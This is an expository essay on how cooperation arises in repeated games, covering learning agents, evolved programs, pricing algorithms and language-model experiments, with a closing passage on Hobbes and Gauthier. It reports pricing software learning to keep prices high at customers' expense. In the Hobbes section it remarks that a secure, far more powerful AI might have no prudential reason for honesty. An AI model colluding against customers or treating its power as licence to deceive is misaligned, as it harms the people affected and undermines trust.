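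Foerster and his co-authors used payoffs equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a δ of 0.96. Pairs of ordinary learners played in a way consistent with tit-for-tat 20.8 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for pairs of opponent-shapers. The table gives average points per round from a related experiment.

| Pair | First learner | Second learner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | 1.01 | 1.01 |
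| Shaper and ordinary | 1.72 | 1.46 |
| Shaper and shaper | 1.96 | 1.96 |

A shaper therefore gets more than an ordinary partner, as an extortioner would, but does better still with another shaper.

One weakness of the method was that each learner in these experiments could inspect the other's exact strategy. The researchers also tried a game in which a player who took a coin of the other's colour gained 1 point and the other lost 2. Learners that could inspect each other took coins of their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. Those that had to infer the other's strategy from its moves did so only about 60 per cent of the time. *COLA* (2022) points out that the method is also inconsistent, because it assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is false when both players use it.

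### From extortion to cooperation

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) proposes an explanation of why learning-aware agents come to cooperate. Such an agent does best against an ordinary learner by extorting it, but when two learning-aware agents try to extort each other, both end up cooperating more. The method needed some agents to learn quickly and others slowly.

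Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that one kind of agent could fill both roles. Their agents are small neural networks that read the whole history of the current game before each move, so they can adapt to an opponent during a game. Training changes the networks themselves more slowly, over many games.

Each game lasted 100 rounds, with payoffs again equivalent to 3, 2, 1 and 0. The agents played half their games against another learning agent and half against fixed memory-one strategies with random probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. Weis and her colleagues tried two training methods, a standard one and one in which the agent predicts how the game will continue and favours moves that lead to better predicted results. Agents trained by either method came to cooperate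 with one another.

To find out why, the researchers separated the process into stages:

1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to work out what it was facing during the game and to switch to the best reply.
2. They stopped that agent's training and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion, exploiting the first one's readiness to adapt.
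3. They trained two of these extortioners against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation within a game, and further training strengthened the change.

Two of Press and Dyson's extortioners would have ended up defecting against each other, because neither ever adapts. These agents had needed to adapt to the fixed strategies, and they kept that ability, so each could respond to the other's pressure. Their cooperation did not require concern for the other player, since each was trained only to increase its own score.

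Two changes to the training led to mutual defection instead. In one, the agents played only other learners. Without a variety of opponents, they had no reason to learn to adapt during a game. In the other, the agents still met the full mixture but received a description of each opponent at the start. They could then choose a reply without learning anything during the game, so an extortioner had little to exploit, and the extra information left all the learning agents worse off.

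The theorem by Kreps and his co-authors relied on doubt about one particular strategy, tit-for-tat. Weis and colleagues used a broad range of memory-one strategies, and it is unclear how much that range could change before cooperation failed. Their game also had a fixed length of 100 rounds, which would in principle allow backward induction, but they considered this long enough for such small networks to play as if the game had no end.

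The third stage was less reliable with the standard training method. Pairs of extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but some later returned to defection, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. The full mixture produced cooperation with both methods, so the evidence for the main result is stronger than the evidence for this part of the explanation.

### When agents judge each other's intentions

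In those games, agents always made the moves they intended. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) studies agents that try to judge whether a defection was deliberate or accidental. The agents know how often moves go wrong and learn how their partner tends to respond. They played 5,000 rounds with the standard payoffs. Mahadew and Shock compared them with simpler agents that treat every move as deliberate.

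Without noise, the agents that judged intentions and the simpler agents both cooperated almost perfectly with their own kind. When 5 per cent of moves went wrong, the agents that judged intentions cooperated more than the simpler ones. But their cooperation collapsed as the error rate rose from 10 to 15 per cent, until both players cooperated in only a quarter of rounds, the same share as two tit-for-tat players in a long game with mistakes. The simpler agents' cooperation declined gradually.

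The probabilities help explain the collapse. If moves go wrong with probability ε, an agent that sees its partner defect once should think an accident more likely than a deliberate choice only if it was already more than 1 − ε sure that the partner meant to cooperate. The table compares this threshold with what the agents had learned by round 500.

| Moves that go wrong | Confidence needed to excuse one defection | Confidence after mutual cooperation | Estimated chance of five cooperative rounds |
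|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 95.4% | 79% |
| 10% | 90% | 90.7% | 61% |
| 15% | 85% | 76.1% | 26% |

The agents planned five rounds ahead, so the table's last column matters most. At 15 per cent noise, they expected their partner to turn hostile within those five rounds, and they were often right. An accident could lead one agent to retaliate. The other would correctly classify the retaliation as deliberate and respond in kind, which confirmed the first agent's expectation of hostility. The estimates at round 500 may partly reflect a breakdown that had already begun, so the table can't show exactly where it started.

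This collapse did not happen against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat follows the same rule however suspicious its partner becomes. Slower learning also helped. In preliminary tests at 10 per cent noise, agents that updated their picture of the partner every 50 rounds averaged 2.76 points against agents of the same type, while those that updated every 5 rounds averaged 1.93. Slower updating resembles the leniency of the people in Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's noisy experiment.

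### Programs that stop stealing

In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) investigated whether cooperation could evolve without memory or lasting partners. They simulated 16,384 programs, each starting as 32 random bytes of machine code for the Z80, a simple microprocessor. In every cycle, each program received 24 units of energy and met another program at random. The two then ran at the same time in shared memory. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy was more likely to run the next instruction.

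The programs had to evolve code to copy themselves over their partner, because they had no built-in instruction for reproducing. They did have an instruction called STEAL, which took energy from the partner but wasted a fifth of it. Suppose copying uses 11 units of energy and a theft takes 10. Two programs that don't steal then gain 13 units each, and two thieves gain 11 each. A lone thief gains 21 and its victim gains 3, so the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.

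Programs that copied themselves emerged from the random bytes, and they came to steal very little. According to the researchers, this is because theft wastes energy, which slows both programs down, while programs that don't steal can build up reserves over several cycles. In one case they traced, a program that didn't steal was fast enough to overwrite a thief before the thief had finished running.

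Waste is only part of the explanation. In a version that made stealing easier to evolve, thieves made up about a fifth of the population on average, whether a theft wasted 75 per cent of the energy or 5 per cent. Their share ranged from 8 to 31 per cent depending on the size of the theft, so stealing became less common but did not disappear.

A simpler model suggests that the order of events also matters. Thieves take over if reproduction depends on the energy programs hold after a meeting, because a successful theft helps them immediately, but cooperators take over if it depends on the energy held before the meeting. When the order can also evolve, cooperators take over unless mutual defection increases the total energy, and even then they keep a substantial share.

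Cooperation was more fragile when some places supplied much more energy than others. Under these conditions, populations that mixed at random declined into simple programs with little energy, while populations whose programs met only their neighbours did well.

Jha and his co-authors acknowledge that these cooperators can do harm. A program that leaves its partner's energy alone may still overwrite the partner's code with its own. Here "cooperation" means only that programs avoid one wasteful kind of harm.

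### Pricing algorithms

Bertrand and colleagues call any strategy other than permanent defection "collusive", a term economists use when firms work together to keep prices high. Pricing software is already common. According to figures they cite, a third of the largest independent sellers on Amazon used it by 2015.

An example shows how two sellers can sustain high prices. Two shops sell the same product, which costs them £10 a unit. Each week, 100 customers buy one unit each from the cheaper shop, or split equally between the shops if the prices are the same. Each customer will pay up to £16, and prices are in whole pounds.

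| Prices | Weekly profits |
|---|---|
| Both charge £16 | £300 each |
| One cuts its price to £15 | £500 for that shop, nothing for the other |
| Both charge £12 | £100 each |

These profits are the standard payoffs multiplied by 100. If both shops charge £12, neither can earn more by changing its own price while the other's stays the same. If both charge £16, either could gain £200 in a week by cutting its price to £15.

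Now suppose that after any price cut, both shops charge £12 for two weeks and then return to £16. A shop that cuts its price earns £500 in the first week and £100 in each of the next two, or £700 in total. It would have earned £900 over the same three weeks by leaving its price alone. The threat of a short price war is enough to keep the price at £16. Customers together pay the shops £400 a week more than they would at £12.

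In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) found that Q-learning programs in a simulated market consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. The programs punished a price cut for a limited period, then gradually raised prices again. The result held with different numbers of sellers and with unequal costs.

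Later work casts doubt on whether the punishment explains the high prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) tests pairs of trained programs with their learning switched off. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, which agrees with the earlier finding. But the best departure from the usual pricing, which could last longer than one period, raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Many pairs were therefore not in equilibrium. Prices stayed high because the programs had not found the more profitable alternative, and a better learner might find it.

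Newer algorithms may come closer to a true equilibrium. Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) studied a more advanced kind of learner that could reach high prices within 50,000 periods. That is about 137 years if prices change once a day, but five weeks if they change every minute. In 36 per cent of simulations, the programs had learned punishments that made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In the others, a cut typically raised profit, but only by a few hundredths of a per cent.

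Prices can also rise without any punishment. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows this can happen with much simpler software, which estimates demand from a faulty model and then sets the best price according to that model. High prices alone are therefore weak evidence that programs have learned to reciprocate. Customers pay more in both cases, but the distinction matters for choosing a remedy.

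Some evidence comes from real markets. Bertrand and colleagues describe a study by Assad and others of German petrol stations, where machine-learning pricing software spread after 2017. Profit margins rose only where several competing stations had adopted it. That pattern fits collusion, but we can't tell from it whether the programs were punishing one another's price cuts.

In the United States, renters have sued over software from RealPage that many landlords use to set rents. According to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the renters alleged a conspiracy to fix and inflate rents. The settling defendants agreed to change their business practices and pay $359,925,000 into a fund for people who had rented affected homes between October 2018 and November 2025. They deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide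 who was right.

Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved the settlement, but a legal expert quoted in the article calls it "not the final word necessarily" on algorithmic pricing. RealPage has also settled with the federal government. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states is continuing with its own case. The District of Columbia has also sued, but a judge has cancelled the trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

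The renters' case concerned an alleged conspiracy among companies, some of which used the same software. It did not test how the law would treat separate programs that each learned to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Penalties for such conduct would also need careful design. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), which considers sellers that use language models, points out that damages increase with the amount customers overpay, while a fixed fine does not.

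## Language models playing repeated dilemmas

The learning algorithms in the previous section start with no information about the games they play. A *language model* is trained on a vast amount of human writing, some of which discusses the prisoner's dilemma. Researchers can therefore describe a game to it in ordinary words and ask for a move. Companies have begun to use such models as agents that buy and negotiate for people, so how these agents treat one another matters in practice.

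### Twenty-five models without a stated goal

Models differ widely in how often they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three *public goods games*, in which players decide how much to pay into a fund that benefits everyone. Most games lasted ten rounds. The prompt gave the payoffs, the number of rounds and all earlier moves, and used neutral letters in place of "cooperate" and "defect". It did not specify a goal for the model.

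Across the ten games, cooperation ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round prisoner's dilemmas. The models differed much less in games of coordination and competition, so the gap in cooperation probably doesn't come from a general inability to understand games.

Cooperation rates also changed sharply between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3 per cent for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. The developers' larger models did not follow these trends consistently. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time, about twice as often as GPT-5.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 35.7 per cent, compared with 56.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro.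 A company that replaces a model with its successor therefore cannot assume that the new one will cooperate as often.

Some comparisons in the study are less reliable because the models faced different opponents. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another, themselves and scripted programs such as tit-for-tat. The nine more capable models played only the scripted programs, once per pairing. Opus 4.6's partners cooperated in about 72 per cent of their moves, while the partners of the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in only half. After the first round, Haiku cooperated about 37 per cent of the time and Opus 68 per cent. If Haiku's partners had made the same mix of moves as Opus's, and Haiku had responded to each kind of move as it actually did, it would have cooperated about 51 per cent of the time. Part of the gap may therefore come from the difference in opponents, although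 a model's own behaviour also affects how its partners play.

The overall cooperation rate is also a rough measure because one of the four prisoner's dilemmas had a temptation payoff of 7, which makes taking turns at exploitation more profitable than steady cooperation. Two models that took turns in this way would score only 50 per cent for cooperation.

The way models responded to their partners is more informative. The table gives the percentage of the time that five of them cooperated.

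| | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 (last) | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Most of the models that cooperated often were reciprocators. Affonso illustrates Opus 4.6 with a reply in which it forgives a partner's defection, but the model forgave less than one time in twenty. The oddest result came from Meta's LLaMA 3.3 70B, which cooperated 14.3 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 22.2 per cent after a partner defected, so a partner could get more cooperation from it by defecting.

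### What a known last round can reveal

A player who cooperates only to protect later rounds has no reason to cooperate in a round that both players know is the last. The player can work this out without backward induction, since it only needs to know that no rounds follow. Cooperation in the last round could therefore be a sign of a disposition to cooperate whether or not it benefits the player.

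Affonso interprets the results for Opus 4.6 this way, and suggests that training has made the model value cooperation for its own sake. People usually cooperate only 10 to 20 per cent of the time in a known last round. Gemini 3 Pro's drop to zero looks strategic by comparison. It resembles the threshold strategies in experiments by Embrey and colleagues, where students learned to cooperate up to a planned round and then defect. If Gemini had reasoned back from the last round to the first and expected its partners to do the same, it would have defected from the start.

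But tit-for-tat, a program too simple to value fairness, also cooperates in the last round if its partner has just cooperated. Opus 4.6 followed nearly the same rule throughout. It cooperated about as often in round 10 as in round 9, and many of its last-round defections were probably retaliation against scripted partners that had just defected. It may have valued cooperation, or it may have kept reciprocating without considering that the game was about to end. Affonso accepts that the experiment can't rule out the second explanation.

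A model that receives a table of points and no stated goal could reasonably assume that it should help both players do well. The points would then not be its payoffs in the game-theoretic sense, so cooperating in the last round would be neither a mistake nor a sacrifice.

A drop to zero is also ambiguous, because textbooks explain that players defect in the last round and a model could repeat that lesson without weighing its options. In their written reasoning, Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation until round 9, then switched to words such as "strategic" and "defect". Claude models mentioned fairness two to three times as often as other developers' models did. This reasoning doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because it shows how a model justifies a move, which may not be what produced it.

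### Models that play for their own points

Stating the goal can reduce the ambiguity. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instructed six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas: a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0; a three-player public goods game; a trust game; and the *traveler's dilemma*, in which two players each name a price and whoever names the lower price gets a bonus.

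In single rounds, the recent models defected almost every time, whether or not they reasoned at length before answering. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, often cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also tested in Affonso's study, where it cooperated in about a third of last rounds. A single round offers the same incentives as a last round, so an explicit instruction seems to have overridden the model's disposition to cooperate, if it had one.

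The models then played repeatedly with the same partner. After each round there was an 80 per cent chance of another, and the models could see the last three rounds. The researchers measured success on a scale from 0, the payoff if everyone defects, to 1, the payoff if everyone cooperates fully. The average score across all pairings and games rose from 0.07 in single rounds to 0.59 with repetition.

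These conditions favoured cooperation. In their prisoner's dilemma, a δ of 0.5 is enough to make cooperation an equilibrium. At 0.8, grim trigger is a better choice than permanent defection for a player who is more than 25 per cent confident that the partner will play grim trigger. Changing δ to 0.7 or 0.9 made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Cooperation is risk dominant at all three values, so this result does not show that the models were indifferent to the future.

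Tewolde and colleagues also used the replicator dynamics to simulate people gradually switching to the models that scored best. The simulation started with equal shares of all six models and ran for 1,000 steps. In single rounds, selection removed GPT-4o, the most cooperative model, and the average fell to 0.02. With repetition, the average rose to 0.99. Defecting scores well in a single round, but when the game repeats, partners can respond and the defector loses points.

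Selection chose among the same six models throughout, so the 0.99 does not show that cooperation would last indefinitely. In García and van Veelen's simulations, mutation kept undermining reciprocity. New models or carelessly written instructions could do the same in a real market.

The researchers had GPT-5.2, one of the six players, sort the models' written reasons into 15 categories. The most common were increasing one's own score and finding the best strategic reply. Dislike of inequality and conformity to social norms almost never appeared. Because the researchers told the models to pursue points for themselves, these reasons partly repeat the instructions. Still, they suggest that the models could recognise when cooperation served a selfish goal.

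### Reputation, mediators and contracts

Repetition is only one way to make cooperation rational. Tewolde and colleagues compared it with three others in the same four games.

| Arrangement | Average score | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partners, with their recent records | 0.32 | not calculated |
| New partners, with their records and those of their earlier partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
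| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all of these arrangements can support full cooperation. But as with the folk theorem, universal defection is also an equilibrium, so only an experiment can show what the models will do.

In the reputation games, each model met a new partner every round and saw how that partner had recently behaved. The models could reward partners who had treated others well, which is called indirect reciprocity, but they mostly didn't. They cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record. When a partner had just defected, they defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time.

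The fuller records lowered the average score, even though they let a player tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning had the highest score under repetition, 0.65, but scored only 0.09 with the fuller records. Longer histories also reduced cooperation, so the models may have had trouble using so much information. A few defectors can also do more damage under this arrangement, because everyone keeps meeting them.

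Cooperation also fell as the chance of another round increased, the opposite of what theory predicts. Tewolde and colleagues leave open the question of why indirect reciprocity is weak in language models.

A *mediator* is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and playing independently earns at most 1. If the partner doesn't delegate, delegating is the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than playing independently, and players need only trust that the mediator will follow its published plan.

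A *contract* changes the payoffs by moving points between players. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Cooperating now earns 2 points whatever the partner does and defecting earns 1, so the dilemma disappears.

The models proposed the mediators or contracts themselves, voted on them and then decided whether to use the winning proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other players did. Contracts did better than mediators at first because GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate, even to a sound mediator.

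Models did not always share the gains from contracts evenly. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in these games.

Mediators and contracts also bring back the binding commitments that Axelrod excluded from his tournaments. Someone has to enforce them, whereas repetition requires only that the players remember earlier rounds. Even so, repetition does almost as well as mediators and contracts once selection has removed the weaker models.

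Developers could instead *fine-tune* the models, which means training them further for a particular purpose. Tewolde and colleagues cite 2025 work by Tennant and others and by Piche and others on training models towards moral choices. They point out that this depends on developers or users choosing to do it, and they doubt that the resulting behaviour would withstand strong incentives to exploit others. A mediator or a contract, by contrast, can work with selfish agents.

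### Strategies that models write in advance

Researchers can ask a model to write a complete strategy instead of asking it for one move at a time. Willis and others developed this method, and Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used it with four models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies, then turned them into computer programs. The programs played 1,000-round matches with the standard payoffs.

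The scores determined which kinds of player spread in simulated populations of 12, until only one kind was left. Zúñiga Bolívar used three prompt styles with each model, for a total of 12 settings, and ran each simulation 500 times. The table shows how often aggressive players took over.

| Starting population | Moves reversed by accident | Aggressive wins if scores made no difference | Actual aggressive wins |
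|---|---|---|---|
| Four of each kind | None | 33% | 2–27% |
| Four of each kind | 10% | 33% | 14–40% |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other kind | None | 67% | 12–65% |
| Eight aggressive, two of each other kind | 10% | 67% | 52–77% |

When there were equal numbers of each kind of player and no noise, cooperative players won most often in 10 of the 12 settings, and neutral players narrowly beat them in the other two. This count exaggerates the difference between cooperative and neutral players, who often behaved almost identically. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cooperative and neutral strategies each won 49 per cent of runs with the standard prompt. The decline of the aggressive strategies is a more reliable result than the cooperative players' lead over neutral ones.

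The experiment measures how well the strategies compete. Although Zúñiga Bolívar calls the result a cooperative bias, it doesn't show which kind of strategy the models prefer, because the prompts asked for equal numbers of each. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.4 Mini's cooperative strategies earned 3 points a round with one another and 1.07 against aggressive ones, which earned about 1.08. The cooperative strategies won because they also retaliated, and the scores are much like those of tit-for-tat players and unconditional defectors in a long game.

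Most of the aggressive players' success in the last row of the table reflects their head start. They make up two thirds of the population, so they would win two thirds of the time by chance. They beat that figure in only three settings, and in one of those, at 70 per cent, the excess is small enough to be chance. Noise, which also harms tit-for-tat, seems to have removed most of the cooperators' advantage while giving the aggressive players little advantage.

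Models could also improve their aggressive strategies by criticising and rewriting them. Even without noise, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rewritten aggressive strategies took over 59 per cent of the populations in which they started as the majority, up from 12 per cent before. But they now averaged 2.43 points with one another, which they could only do by cooperating often. Like the mean machines in Probst's simulations, they could win without making the whole population defect.

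In *Not a Monolith* (2026), Zúñiga Bolívar repeated the experiment with models from four Chinese companies. Cooperative strategies led in 6 of 12 settings, or in 9 of 12 when a different model turned the written strategies into code. The count changed so easily because cooperative and neutral players were often nearly tied. Aggressive players won at most 23 per cent of runs in any setting with equal numbers of each type of player and no noise. The Chinese models differed more from one another than they did, as a group, from the Western ones.

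Studies disagree about which developers' models are the most cooperative. Zúñiga Bolívar reports that Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found Gemini models aggressive and OpenAI's cooperative in evolutionary tournaments where the chance of a game ending varied. Zúñiga Bolívar found a similar contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. In Affonso's study, however, Gemini 3 Flash cooperated far more than OpenAI's small GPT-5 models. Testing a particular model in a particular game is therefore more reliable than judging it by its developer.

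Larger populations may also behave differently. According to Zúñiga Bolívar, Willis and others simulated hundreds of agents that copied successful strategies from one another, and newer models made outcomes worse for the group. It is unclear whether population size or the method of copying explains the difference.

### Contributing when it cannot help

Language models can cooperate at a high rate without taking the stakes into account. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five newer models in a six-player game. Each player starts with 40 units of money and can add 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. The target is 120 units, an equal share of which is 20 units per player. If the group falls short, there is a known risk that everyone loses whatever they have left.

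If everyone contributes an equal share, the group reaches the target and each player keeps 20 units. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 units when the risk is 10 per cent and 20 when it is 50 per cent. At 90 per cent the average is only 4, so reaching the target is much better.

When each model played with copies of itself, four of the five paid about 20 units at every risk above zero. Four also contributed when the risk was zero, although this cost them money and helped nobody. The original prompt included the term "climate account" and a target that the group "must" reach, so the researchers tried neutral wording. They then added a statement that only the player's own final payment mattered. The table shows the average contribution at zero risk.

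| | Original prompt | Neutral wording | Neutral wording and selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Stating the selfish goal changed the behaviour of three models that removing the moral language had hardly affected, but it did not make most of them sensitive to the size of the risk. Claude Haiku and Gemini still contributed about 20 units when the risk was only 10 per cent. Great caution could explain that, but not contributions at zero risk. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed much less at low risk (7.7 units) than at high risk (20.1 units).

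When asked separately under the original prompt, three of the models usually identified which option earned more on average at a given risk, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game. A model's ability to identify the right choice is therefore weak evidence that it will make that choice.

The experiment also casts doubt on the last-round test. Qwen3-235B typically contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of its copies reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. If the risk is 90 per cent and the other players will pay their share, a selfish player should pay the last 2 units, because paying leaves 20 for certain while withholding leaves a one in ten chance of keeping 22. Qwen withheld the money as often when the group needed it as when the group didn't, so a sudden drop in contributions in the last round need not be strategic.

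The models responded more to their partners than to the risk, though not always sensibly. Playing with five scripted players who never contributed, Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become impossible to reach. People respond more than models to whether they keep the same partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) uses comparison data in which human cooperation was 56.1 per cent with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing ones. With changing partners, the cooperation of five small open models fell slightly, stayed the same or rose. This comparison is weak evidence, because the models were old and the prompt asked them to behave like human decision-makers.

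Huynh and colleagues then simulated populations in which agents copied models that earned more. In a population of six, where everyone plays in the same group, selection favoured Qwen, which earned more than the others by contributing less. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent when the researchers chose models at random. In a population of 30, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini, which contributed its exact share. Extortion strategies, like Qwen, did best in very small populations, for much the same reason.

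### Why the findings differ

The models were asked to do different things in these studies, so the results seem to contradict one another if each is taken as a measure of how cooperative language models are.

| Study | Instruction | Partners | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affonso | No goal | Scripted programs, and other models in some cases | Share of cooperative moves |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximise your own points | Other models | Points, compared with full cooperation |
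| Zúñiga Bolívar | Write strategies of three given kinds | Strategies by the same model | Which kind takes over |
| Huynh and colleagues | No goal, or a selfish one | Copies, scripted players and other models | Contributions to the pool |

When given no goal, many models cooperate, reciprocate or contribute an equal share by default. When given a selfish goal, they largely stop doing so where cooperation can't benefit them, as in single-round games or when the risk is zero. Where partners can respond, several models cooperate out of self-interest, and selection can favour them for it. These results support the view that repetition makes cooperation worthwhile much more than they support the idea that models have a fixed generous or selfish character.

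Low cooperation isn't always selfish, because models can fail to help even when they have nothing to gain by holding back. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) built a game in which helping cost nothing and told eight models to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17 per cent of the best possible result, while the less capable o3-mini achieved 50 per cent.

Models' familiarity with the prisoner's dilemma makes these results harder to interpret. Even when the moves are labelled with neutral letters, a model may well recognise the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Axelrod used. It could then recall that tit-for-tat won his tournaments, much as the entrants in his second tournament had read about the first. Reciprocity would still be useful to such a model, but its use of reciprocity would not be independent evidence that agents discover the strategy for themselves. The agents that Weis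 and colleagues trained from scratch provide better evidence on that point.

In Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment, one style of prompt disguised the game as a practical situation, such as a trade negotiation. With this prompt, all four models wrote more varied strategies, and aggressive players won more often when the three kinds of player started in equal numbers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the aggressive players' share of wins rose from 2 to 24 per cent. This is what one would expect if the ordinary prompt led the models to recall standard solutions. But the models also had to translate their answers back into the terms of the game, and could have lost some detail in doing so.

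Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this is because the game is simple or appears often in training data. In the repeated traveler's dilemma and public goods game, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round.

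## From cooperation to morality: Hobbes, Gauthier and Danielson's programs

Self-interested people and programs can cooperate when a game repeats. Some philosophers go further and claim that moral rules are the rules self-interested agents have reason to keep. If they are right, morality needs no foundation beyond prudence, and a selfish but intelligent agent could work out the moral rules unaided.

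### Hobbes and the Foole

Thomas Hobbes gave an early version of the argument in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature" (Standard Ebooks, online). He defines injustice as breaking a covenant, or binding agreement. He then imagines a "Foole" who accepts this definition but asks why people should keep a covenant when they would gain by breaking it.

The temptation is clearest when the other party has already kept their side of the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) models this case as a prisoner's dilemma in which Claudia moves first and Laura second. With the standard payoffs, Laura gains 2 points by breaking her promise after Claudia has kept hers. Claudia will therefore break her own promise first if she suspects that Laura reasons like the Foole.

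Hobbes replies that nobody can survive alone where there is no common power to keep order, so everyone needs allies. People who think it reasonable to deceive their allies can join a group only if its members misjudge them. Relying on that mistake is unwise, even if the deception happens to succeed.

Robert Sugden and the philosopher Brian Skyrms were among the first to see an early form of the folk theorem in this reply, with exclusion as the punishment. The strength of the reply depends on how often the group catches cheats. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a cheat who is caught gets 1 point a round from then on instead of 3. Breaking a covenant gains 2 points and risks 18 discounted future points, so the cheat gains on average if the chance of being caught is below one in nine. Hobbes would answer that nobody can be sure the chance is that low. That is sound advice about risk, but it gives no reason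 for honesty to someone who is sure.

The Foole's boldest example is a man who seizes a kingdom and no longer has to fear anyone. Hobbes answers that nobody can reasonably expect such an attempt to succeed, and that if one did, others would learn to try the same. This doesn't answer someone whose position is secure, which could be the case for an AI far more powerful than people.

### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

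In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without relying on punishment. He contrasted two kinds of agent. A *straightforward maximiser* always does whatever benefits her most. A *constrained maximiser* keeps to a fair plan if she expects her partner to do so too, even when she could gain more by cheating. She does not cooperate with people she expects to exploit her.

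In a lasting relationship, a straightforward maximiser and a constrained maximiser might both play tit-for-tat because it benefits them. In a single encounter, or in a round that both players know is the last, only the constrained maximiser would cooperate. Gauthier's argument is therefore about which disposition a person should want to have before the encounter begins, and is not a result about repeated games.

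Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, sets out the argument for the case where everyone's disposition is visible. Nobody will cooperate with a straightforward maximiser. A constrained maximiser does equally badly against straightforward maximisers, but she gets the benefits of cooperation whenever she meets another constrained maximiser.

Real people can only partly see one another's dispositions, so Gauthier also considered agents who are *translucent*. The payoffs are 1 for exploiting someone, 2/3 for mutual cooperation, 1/3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and *r* is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two constrained maximisers meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained maximiser, he deceives and exploits her with probability *q*. In all other cases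 both players defect.

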